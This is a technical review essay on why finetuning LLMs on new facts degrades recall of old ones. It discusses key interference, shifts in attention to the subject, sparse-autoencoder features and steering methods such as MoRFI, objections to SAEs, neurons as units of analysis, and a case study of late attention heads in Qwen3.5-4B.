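A training step of size $\eta$ goes the opposite way, so it adds $\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^{\top}$ to the memory. The effect on an old subject $h$ is

$$u_y^{\top} \Delta W k_h = \eta\; u_y^{\top}(u_a - \bar{u}) \times k_j^{\top} k_h$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. It determines how much of the update reaches the old fact.

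Small invented vectors show the effect. Let Italy be $(1, 0)$ and Greece $(0, 1)$, and let the memory contain only Milan, with key $(1, 0)$ and answer Italy. Milan then scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, so before training it scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, and the softmax gives Italy a probability of 0.69. One step with $\eta = 1$ toward Greece uses

$$u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} = (0, 1) - (0.69, 0.31) = (-0.69, 0.69)$$

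The overlap with Milan is 0.8, so Milan's scores change by $(-0.55, 0.55)$. The same calculation for Loc_fcfb46ee, trained separately, gives a much smaller change.

| New subject, assigned to Greece | Key | Overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bergadena | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

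Both new subjects now lead to Greece, as intended, but learning Bergadena has also moved Milan to Greece.

The step left Milan's original term in the matrix and added another, so it did not erase the old fact. In this example, a different query can still recover it. A query with the key $(0.6, -0.8)$ has no overlap with Bergadena and an overlap of 0.6 with Milan, so it scores 0.6 for Italy and 0 for Greece. With thousands of new facts whose keys point in many directions, there may be no query that recovers the old fact and has no overlap with any of them, and then erasure and lost access would be the same in practice.

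For many new facts, the account predicts that the chance of forgetting subject $h$ is roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j (k_j^{\top} k_h)^2$$

where $m_h$ is the old answer's lead over its nearest rival, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $g$ is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead should be easier to lose. Maybe-known facts did suffer more than highly known ones, falling by about 21 points compared with 13.

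The formula fits the results less well when the measured similarities are used as overlaps. A million random identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, since no squared cosine is above 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps all the vectors share a large common part that raises every cosine without mixing up facts. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during finetuning, although their own measurements show that the keys move.

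### When the question outweighs the subject

A model can also lose an answer without any change to the weights that store it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, prove this for a one-layer transformer with one attention head. The transformer takes a subject token and a token for the type of question. The head adds up what its value matrix associates with each token, weighted by attention.

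Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject's token contributes 4 to "painter" and the token for the occupation question contributes 2 to "actor". With attention $\alpha$ on the subject and the rest on the question token, "painter" scores $4\alpha$ and "actor" scores $2(1-\alpha)$. The model answers "painter" when $\alpha$ is above one third. Below that, it answers "actor", a plausible occupation unrelated to the person, even though the value matrix still links the person to "painter". If that link were weaker, the model would need more attention on the subject to recall the fact.

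Finetuning shifts attention toward whichever token better predicts the answer. When the model has stored a fact only weakly, the token that marks the question type often predicts the answer better than the subject does. That token appears with every subject, so the shift affects all facts of that relation.

To test this in full-sized models, Ghosal and colleagues finetuned them on questions whose answer was always the USA for country, soccer for sport and actor for occupation. One training set used well-known subjects and the other used obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, accuracy was 44.5 per cent after training on well-known subjects and 37.4 per cent after training on obscure ones. In Llama-7B, the model trained on obscure subjects also put less attention on the subject.

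Both models scored above the 20.1 per cent that the original model reached from a prompt alone. The experiment therefore shows how well finetuning helps a model recall old facts, but it is weaker evidence on whether finetuning erases them. It also doesn't isolate the mechanism in the proof, because other weights changed along with attention.

### Attention to the name, and its recovery

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar loss of attention with invented people. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 people, then used half of these people as known examples in finetuning and kept the other half for testing. Another 1,000 people were unknown to the model until finetuning. When the finetuning questions about birth years were about unknown people, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from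 55 to 25 per cent. Accuracy on their other details fell by at most about 3 points.

As the share of unknown facts rose, the model's attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their values before finetuning reduced the loss of accuracy. But on questions about real facts from Wikidata, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the name fell further, so the drop in attention can't be the whole explanation for the lost accuracy.

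A variant with reasoning questions gives better evidence for lost access. One question asked for the tenth anniversary of a person's death, which requires knowing the year of death. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on this question with unknown people, its accuracy on the test people fell from 67.7 to 9.1 per cent. Yet its accuracy on the direct question "When did this person die?" was 66.9 per cent, compared with 66.5 before. The years of death were still in the weights, but the model could no longer access them when answering the anniversary question.

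Recall of people's university subjects held up less well. Using unknown people in a question comparing two people's subjects lowered accuracy on the direct question about a person's subject from 29.7 to 15.7 per cent.

The damage depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Performance fell by 25.6 per cent on the reasoning questions used in training with unknown facts, by 16.6 per cent on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words. This resembles the dependence on request forms, except that here the model learned the facts before finetuning.

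Dang and colleagues also restored much of the lost accuracy with KnownPatch, a method that trains the model on unknown facts first and adds a small number of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Adding even 5 per cent at the end worked better than mixing the same examples throughout training. Attention to the name rose as well.

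The known examples at the end were about other people, so the model did not relearn the test facts. In another test, the examples left out one kind of detail, and accuracy on that detail still improved substantially. If the earlier training had erased the test people's birth years, examples about other people's universities could not have restored them. However, the main comparison is with a model trained on the same data in shuffled order, so it measures what the final model retains more directly than what it lost and regained. Other researchers have recovered lost answers by steering single sparse features, which would also be hard to explain if the facts were gone.

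A side result from Kaplan and colleagues suggests the same thing. Training only on highly known facts lowered accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent, although the model learned no new facts that could have replaced them. They suggest that this training favours a kind of retrieval that works for highly known facts but fails for weakly known ones.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

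Models often can't access facts they have encoded, even when they haven't been finetuned on new ones. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, for example, models could recall some encoded facts only after they were given the text that leads up to the fact in a Wikipedia article.

In that study, model size affected encoding more than recall. The share of facts that Gemma 3 neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter version. The share that it encoded but failed to recall rose, reaching up to 40 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rarest facts and 99.5 per cent of the most popular ones, but it directly recalled 63 per cent of the encoded rare facts and 85 per cent of the encoded popular ones.

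When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded. The questions needed no chain of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models retrieve the answer. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, attribute such gains partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model writes down while reasoning.

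Calderon and colleagues' results show that even several wrong answers to differently worded questions are poor evidence that a fact was erased. Wrong answers on Gekhman and colleagues' test for unknown facts are also poor evidence of erasure, because all of its prompts are ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after finetuning, so their results can't show that finetuning caused the wrong answers.

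### Where the explanations conflict

Random identifiers did almost no harm, which is hard to explain by shifted attention. If learning unknown facts through one question makes the model attend less to the name in that question, identifiers should do as much harm as name-like places. Shifted attention could still be the explanation if the model learns to treat identifiers and ordinary names differently, which its query and key matrices allow.

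A second difficulty is that the full loss of accuracy also occurred in the freezing experiment, which trained only the feedforward networks and left the attention heads' parameters unchanged. The heads may still have attended to different positions, because the feedforward networks changed the vectors the heads received. In that case, the weaker attention to the name would result from damage outside the heads.

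Interference explains the death-year results less well, because if new facts had corrupted the vectors at the test people's names, answers to the direct question should have gotten worse along with answers to the anniversary question. Finetuning may cause interference at the subject's tokens in some cases and a failure to use an intact subject vector in others.

Nobody has yet applied a recovery test to the facts that disappear in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. One test would take the real places that the model gets wrong after learning a million name-like ones, and prompt it with the Wikipedia text that precedes each answer. Another would train the model briefly on other known places, as in KnownPatch. If most of the answers returned, even a 39-point loss would be mainly a loss of access. Otherwise, erasure would become more likely, although another prompt might still recover them.

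## Whether sparse features carry the answer

An SAE feature might be active whenever a model is about to answer "Paris". Finding this correlation only requires recording the feature's activation on many prompts, but showing that the feature affects the answer requires steering or ablation. The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature in ordinary runs, with earlier layers writing the feature's direction into the residual stream and later layers reading it to produce "Paris". Steering alone can't establish this, because steering strongly enough along any of many directions will change a model's answer.

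A feature can also affect recall without containing any answer, for example by controlling how strongly attention heads read from "France". The most closely studied features in factual recall seem to work more like this.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and 9B because a public set of SAEs, Gemma Scope, covers every layer of these models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

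They then recorded every feature at the last token of each name and computed a separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. The score for unknown names has the opposite sign. In the 2B model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. To find general features, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four entity types. The top feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

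The evidence so far is only correlational. To test for causation, the researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks the information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the instruction. The model then refused almost every question, for all four types of entity. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate slightly. In one case, it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

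The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, so these are strong interventions. Another experiment added nothing. The researchers edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-name direction $d$, a row vector of length 1:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model itself uses the direction, because the edit only removes something the model would otherwise have written. But the edit applies at every token, so it doesn't show that refusal depends on the direction at the name in particular.

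The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the chat model learned to refuse to answer during finetuning. Finetuning therefore seems to have based a new behaviour on a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining, which supports the reuse view. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The same directions also change how strongly late attention heads attend to a name. In Gemma 2 2B, heads L18H5 and L20H3 move facts from a name to the last token, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction at a known name, these heads attended to the name less. Adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect. The direction probably alters the key at the name, which changes how strongly the heads' queries match that position.

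This directly links a sparse feature in the middle layers to the heads that read out an answer. But the feature is the same for Michael Jordan and LeBron James, so it can't determine which team or birthplace the model names. It regulates how much the heads read from the name, and the facts have to come from the rest of the vector. Ghosal et al. and Dang et al. found that finetuning on unknown facts also lowers attention to the subject. A stronger unknown-name feature could produce that drop, but this connection is speculative.

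The researchers also searched for features just before the answer, where a feature for "Paris" should appear if one exists. They compared correct and incorrect answers in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model. Their best feature, which in ordinary text activates on phrases such as "for reasons unknown", separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. This means it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer and right answer in the expected order 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The feature is somewhat useful for predicting errors but contains no information about the correct answer.

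### How MoRFI selects features

Ferrando and colleagues compared two kinds of name within one model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared many finetuned copies of a model. They used a method called Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification (MoRFI) to look for features that change steadily as the training data contains more unknown facts.

They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven datasets of equal size, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the facts were unknown to the model. For each mixture they had six training lengths, from an early stopping point to 50 epochs. They ran the same evaluation questions through every copy and applied an existing SAE to the middle layer. The SAEs for Llama and Gemma have 32,768 features each, and the one for Mistral has 65,536. MoRFI then works as follows:

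1. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the questions. In each resample, it averages every feature over the questions and the six training lengths, which leaves seven numbers per feature, one for each mixture.
2. It keeps a feature if two statistical tests, Spearman's and Mann-Kendall's, both find a steady rise or fall across the seven numbers (p < 0.05).
3. It ranks the remaining features by how much they changed between the 0 and 100 per cent mixtures, and takes the top 1,000 in each direction.
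4. It retains only features that reach the top 1,000 in every resample.

Spearman's test compares two rankings of the mixtures, one by their share of unknown facts and one by the feature's average activation. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of mixture $i$, and $n = 7$ mixtures,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a feature has the invented averages 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.14, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.30. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/336 = 0.96$. The Mann-Kendall test compares all 21 pairs of mixtures, of which 20 rise and one falls, for a score of 19/21, or 0.90. This feature passes both tests. A feature that jumps once and then moves up and down at random would usually fail, even if its first and last values were far apart. Ranking features by the difference between the two extreme mixtures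 picked only 18 to 41 per cent of the features that MoRFI picked.

This procedure left 160 to 713 candidates for each model and direction of change, or 0.5 to 2.2 per cent of the dictionary. Resampling the questions protects against trends that depend on a few odd questions, but not on a few odd training runs. If a feature happened to be raised in one copy of the model, nearly every resample would show the increase. Averaging over training lengths reduces this risk, and the researchers rely on steering to remove the remaining false positives. MoRFI also averages each feature over all tokens except the opening marker, so a trend doesn't show whether the change occurred at the subject or at the last token.

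### How much one feature recovers

The steering experiments used the copy with the lowest accuracy, the one trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts only. For a feature with direction $\Phi_k$ (scaled to length 1), the researchers changed the middle-layer vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + c\,\alpha\,s\,\Phi_k$$

where $c$ is 1 to add the feature or −1 to subtract it, $s$ is the typical length of a residual stream vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. They tried every candidate at a strength of 0.4, kept up to 40 that improved accuracy, and tuned the strength of each between 0.05 and 0.75. This table shows the best single feature for each model.

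| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With the best feature | Trained on known facts | Relative gain | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.238 | 0.333 | 33.4 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.360 | 19.0 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 0.157 | 0.219 | 0.319 | 39.8 per cent | 38 per cent |

The 33.4 per cent gain for Llama is relative to a low starting accuracy of 0.178, which rose by 6 percentage points to 0.238. The copy trained only on known facts reached 0.333, so the feature closed about 39 per cent of the gap, which is still a lot for one direction out of 32,768.

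The researchers chose features and strengths on the same questions they used to measure the gain, which can inflate the result, but they also tested the chosen settings on 10,481 new questions. The relative gain on the new questions, averaged over four features per model, was 21.9 per cent in Llama, 10.4 in Gemma and 31.3 in Mistral, compared with 20.7, 14.5 and 33.8 on the original questions. Only Gemma's gain fell substantially. Steering also helped copies of the models that had stopped training early, but by less, with a relative gain of 8.0 per cent from Llama's best feature.

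The paper also reports that 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered facts were known to the better model. It defines this figure as

$$R_K = P(\text{known-fact copy right} \mid \text{unsteered copy wrong, steered copy right})$$

$R_K$ is the share of the answers corrected by steering that the copy trained on known facts also had right. It doesn't measure how many of the lost facts steering brought back. If steering corrects 100 answers and that copy had 80 of them right, $R_K$ is 80 per cent, even if thousands of other facts are still missing.

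The accuracies in the table imply that the known-fact copy of Llama was right on between 19 and 41 per cent of the questions that the unsteered copy got wrong. If steering had corrected a random selection of these questions, $R_K$ would have fallen in the same range, but it was between 74 and 87 per cent for Llama's four best features. Steering therefore mostly restores answers that the model could have given after different finetuning, which suggests that the model had lost access to some of the forgotten facts but still stored them.

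Three relations benefited most in all three models: the country a place is in, the capital of a place, and the country where something was created. For one Llama feature, 56.5 per cent of the newly correct answers were about the country of creation. A few countries are probably the right answer to many of those questions, so steering could raise accuracy by making the model favour those countries in general, without helping it retrieve anything about the subject. Scoring the steered model only on less common answers would show how large this effect is.

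### The same vector for every question

The steering vector is identical for every question, so it can't specify "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. The particular answer must come from somewhere else. The constant output that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has the same limit. Steering can show at most that a feature helps the model retrieve facts or choose the right kind of answer.

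The results only partly support the natural explanation that finetuning disturbed certain features and steering restores them. The next table shows the relative gain in accuracy, in per cent, from the best feature in each group.

| As unknown facts increase, the feature | Steering | Compared with what finetuning did | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rises | subtracts it | reverses the change | 20.6 | 18.5 | 39.2 |
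| falls | adds it | reverses the change | 21.7 | 19.0 | 31.2 |
| rises | adds it | takes the change further | 7.1 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| falls | subtracts it | takes the change further | 33.4 | 11.5 | 39.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the largest gain in recall came from subtracting a feature that finetuning on unknown facts had already weakened. If the models had lost access to their facts because that feature was too weak, weakening it further should have made recall worse.

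Steering also overshoots the difference between the two finetuned copies. In Llama, the average middle-layer vectors of the copies trained on unknown and known facts were 2.03 apart, while steering with the best feature moved the vector by 7.78. Across the twelve features in the table, the intervention was 1.9 to 4.1 times as large as the gap between the copies. Steering therefore puts the model in a state that neither copy normally reaches. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers tolerate a range of middle-layer states and correct for imprecise steering, but say that their results don't establish these directions as the mechanism of forgetting.

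An experiment with the whole shift better supports the idea of reversal. The researchers computed the average difference between the two copies across all SAE features and turned it into a single direction. Subtracting this direction improved accuracy in all three models, and adding it reduced accuracy. Most of the best single features improved accuracy more than the combined direction did, so the researchers conclude that the useful signal is sparse. Part of that advantage may come from picking the best of hundreds of single features, when there was only one combined direction to test.

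The comparisons with other features have a similar weakness. Steering with ten control features that finetuning had left unchanged mostly lowered accuracy, so not every feature helps. For a harder comparison, the researchers tested features that MoRFI had rejected even though they differed greatly between the extreme mixtures. They tested these in sets of 40, at a strength of 0.4, and 11 per cent improved accuracy in Llama, 24 per cent in Gemma and 33 per cent in Mistral. MoRFI's best feature beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 comparisons. But MoRFI's best was picked from at least 160 candidates and the best rejected feature from 40, so one would expect some lead from the larger number of candidates alone. One rejected feature in Mistral also gave a relative gain of 20.8 per cent, so a feature can help without a steady trend.

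### Labels and effects

A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most. One of the helpful Llama features responds to geographic locations and regions, and another to locations, cities and countries. Accuracy rose when the researchers added the first feature and when they subtracted the second. It's hard to explain the gain using the labels when features with such similar labels have opposite effects.

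Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a clear mismatch between a feature's label and its effect, although they studied the style of answers and not facts. In the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was labelled as the disclaimer that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers added the feature strongly, none did. At half that strength, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Steering at only one strength could therefore have supported quite different descriptions of this feature, depending on the strength chosen.

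They also found that random vectors cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third when they distorted the residual stream as much as the features did. Random directions are therefore not a neutral control, and an intervention that outperforms them may only have done less damage.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Dimakopoulos and colleagues discuss several objections to SAEs, including a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs recover structure even from transformers with random weights. A readable feature may therefore reflect the SAE's training or the text it processed rather than something the model learned. Dimakopoulos and colleagues reply that MoRFI treats features only as candidate directions and keeps those that pass the steering test. That test supports the claim that a direction affects accuracy, regardless of where the direction came from, but it doesn't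 show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs.

Another objection is that a feature can change a behaviour without being necessary for it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) shows that a behaviour can return while the relevant features stay suppressed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that suppressing any one of three features left a model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled them with placeholder words. As with attention heads, ablating features one at a time can miss a group that the behaviour depends on.

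Testing whether SAE directions match a model's own units is normally difficult because nobody has a list of those units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a small model whose units are known. It has five layers and was trained on children's stories, and exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward network are active at a time. The output of each network is thus a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure an SAE should recover.

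They trained an SAE on the output of one of these networks and matched each true vector with the closest SAE direction. The average cosine similarity was only 0.465, although the SAE reconstructed the output with an error of 3.8 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses. A transcoder, which learns to predict a feedforward network's output from its input, reached 0.709. The model is tiny, and the SAE was trained on a feedforward output instead of the residual stream, so these results may not carry over to Llama or Gemma.

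A separate objection to transcoders is that many of their features nearly duplicate single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which examined 13 public transcoders. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely match those of the same neuron. Neuron features accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations in the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but were much rarer in early layers.

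Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random seed. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Features that don't reappear seem less likely to reflect the model itself. With a million features, however, neuron features made up only about half of those that reappeared, so larger transcoders seem to find some stable structure beyond single neurons.

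Transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the right phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A name like "Michael Jordan" is such a phrase, so learned features may represent the subjects of facts better than neurons do.

This objection applies only indirectly to MoRFI and to the work of Ferrando and colleagues, because both used SAEs on the residual stream. Many neurons and heads write to that stream, so its features are less likely to match single neurons.

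### Neurons or features as units of factual knowledge

If many features are close to neurons, researchers might look for facts in the neurons directly. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared the two in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each fact, they removed the most active SAE features or the neurons that an earlier method had linked to the fact, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell:

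$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

Another language model was given a description of each unit and predicted when that unit would be active. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

| Units | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
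| Features of the residual stream after the feedforward network | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the feedforward network's activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing one feature of the residual stream lowered the probability by about 60 per cent, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. These features come closer to carrying an answer than those in MoRFI, because the researchers chose them separately for each fact.

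However, the comparison is uneven in two ways. The researchers set neurons directly to zero, but to remove a feature they replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus that feature. Some of the fall may therefore come from reconstruction error. A residual stream feature can also combine the output of many earlier layers, while a neuron belongs to only one layer. The features of the feedforward activations avoid this second problem, and they still outperform the neurons by a wide margin.

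A large fall also doesn't show that a feature represents the answer, because the feature might represent the subject or the relation, and the model needs both. Chen and colleagues tested how selective the features are by varying the share of facts in the input that came from five chosen relations. Features linked to those relations were active mainly when the input contained facts from them, and neurons were much less selective. This shows that the features distinguish one group of relations from others, but not that they distinguish one answer from another, such as Paris from Rome.

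Later research strengthens the case for using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued against the theory of superposition, the usual reason for training SAEs. Researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, followed the essay with a technical paper. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

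Their sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping about 8 per cent of the neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons, so even a small share can be far too many for a person to inspect.

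The evidence about facts in particular comes from Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This may partly explain the low interpretability score in *The Knowledge Microscope*. That score depends only on when a neuron is active, and a neuron can respond to a confusing range of texts and still add the same thing each time.

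One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, pushes the model toward the answer "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The MoRFI features can't push toward a particular answer in this way. But because the neuron is used for two unrelated facts, something else in the model has to activate it for the right subjects.

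Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This fits the additive view better than the idea that each answer has a single feature or neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports, in a case study on models finetuned to have hidden behaviours, that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The same comparison of each neuron before and after finetuning could also be useful for newly taught facts, because it needs no SAE and so avoids applying a base model's dictionary to a model that has since changed.

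## What it takes to show that a few attention heads carry the answer

Researchers have mostly studied sparse features and late attention heads separately. In *L31H14+* (2026), published on Hugging Face, Muskula Rahul tries to connect the two in one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Rahul proposes that earlier layers prepare a factual signal and a small group of late heads carries it to the answer. The prompts, code and results are public, along with a list of caveats, so this is a good case for examining how much each kind of evidence can support.

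### Six heads out of 896

The prompts come in contrasting pairs, with 109 main pairs and seven diagnostic or control pairs. For example, "The chemical symbol for silver is" is paired with the corrupted prompt "The chemical symbol for lead is". The score is the logit difference between the two answers.

Rahul first ranked 896 head slots, a term that covers two kinds of head in this model. Patching each slot separately takes a long time, so the ranking relied partly on an approximation:

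$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the slot's output. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, and the formula assumes that a larger change has a proportionally larger effect. That assumption can fail badly in a nonlinear network, and Rahul uses the ranking only to pick candidates. The most stable candidate was slot 14 of layer 31, the last layer. L23H0, L26H17, L19H11 and L23H8 also recurred, and the main test also included L27H11.

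In that test, Rahul replaced the outputs of all six slots with their averages. The logit difference on the main pairs fell by 1.320, or 57.4 per cent. Rahul had set a threshold of 1.5 in advance, so the run passed only with a warning. The central claim is still marked pending review.

If the percentage compares the average drop with the average starting value, the logit difference fell from about 2.3 to about 1.0. The right answer would still have the higher logit, on average, without any of the six heads. The heads contribute a lot, but the rest of the difference comes from elsewhere in the model.

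The drop was about 49 times as large on the main pairs as on the controls. This ratio is not decisive, because seven pairs are very few and one control prompt, "The chemical symbol for energy is", has no right answer. The model probably has little preference between the symbols for silver and lead on that prompt, so an ablation has little to remove.

The documentation reports no comparison with random sets of six slots, no test on new prompts, and no test of whether the six are sufficient. The ablation therefore supports only the claim that averaging out these six slots weakens the preference for the right answer on these prompts.

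### The gap between layer 14 and the late heads

Rahul also trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14, with 20,480 features of which 32 are active at a time, and set selected features to zero at the last token. Feature 18641 had the largest effect. It was active on 53 pairs, and zeroing it lowered the logit difference by about 0.044, which is 3 per cent of the drop from ablating the six slots. Features that were active on more prompts had weaker effects, and Rahul treats them as clues to what the model represents.

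Layer 14 may still be important. The answer may depend on many features together, or the features may have been tested at the wrong token. If facts gather at the subject's tokens, much of what the model has retrieved about silver could still be at the word "silver" in layer 14, and setting a feature to zero at the last token would not affect it.

Source tracing, a search for the earlier tokens and layers that supply a head's signal, covered three of the six slots and gave its clearest result for L23H0. But the example command for tracing L23H0 covers layers 16 to 22, all above the autoencoder. The documentation reports no test that connects feature 18641 to L23H0 or L31H14, and the feature and the two heads could each affect the answer independently.

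*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about patching heads one at a time, which can't reveal which head feeds which. Path patching can. For a feature and a group of heads, a simple version would turn the feature off, hold the heads' outputs at their normal values, and compare the two drops:

$$\text{share through the heads} = 1 - \frac{\text{drop with feature off, heads held}}{\text{drop with feature off}}$$

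If holding the six slots reduced the drop from 0.044 to 0.011, three quarters of the feature's effect would pass through them. With an effect this small, the experiment would need many prompts to separate the result from noise.

The weights can help choose which paths to test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores how well the directions one component writes match the directions another reads:

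$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

$W$ is the writer's matrix, $R$ is the reader's, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A sparse feature could also be the writer, but Wang leaves that to future work. A high score means only that a channel exists, and an intervention is needed to show that the model uses that channel for chemical symbols.

### Head labels in a hybrid model

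The label L31H14 looks like a label for a head in GPT-2, but Qwen3.5-4B has two kinds of layer. According to the model card from Qwen, the layers come in groups of four. Three use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the fourth uses gated attention. A DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads, and a gated attention layer has 16 query heads. Counting these gives

$$24 \times 32 + 8 \times 16 = 896,$$

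which matches the number of slots in Rahul's ranking. With layers numbered from 0, gated attention occurs in layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. Five of the six slots belong to such layers. L26H17 belongs to a DeltaNet layer, the only kind with enough slots to have a number 17.

A linear attention head combines earlier tokens one by one into a fixed-size memory and reads from that memory, rather than weighting each token separately. L26H17 is such a head, so unlike L31H14, it has no attention weight on "silver" to inspect or knock out.

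The slots also share parts. In a gated attention layer, 16 query heads share four sets of keys and values. In a DeltaNet layer, 32 value heads share 16 sets of queries and keys. Ablating one slot's output leaves the shared parts available to the other slots that use them.

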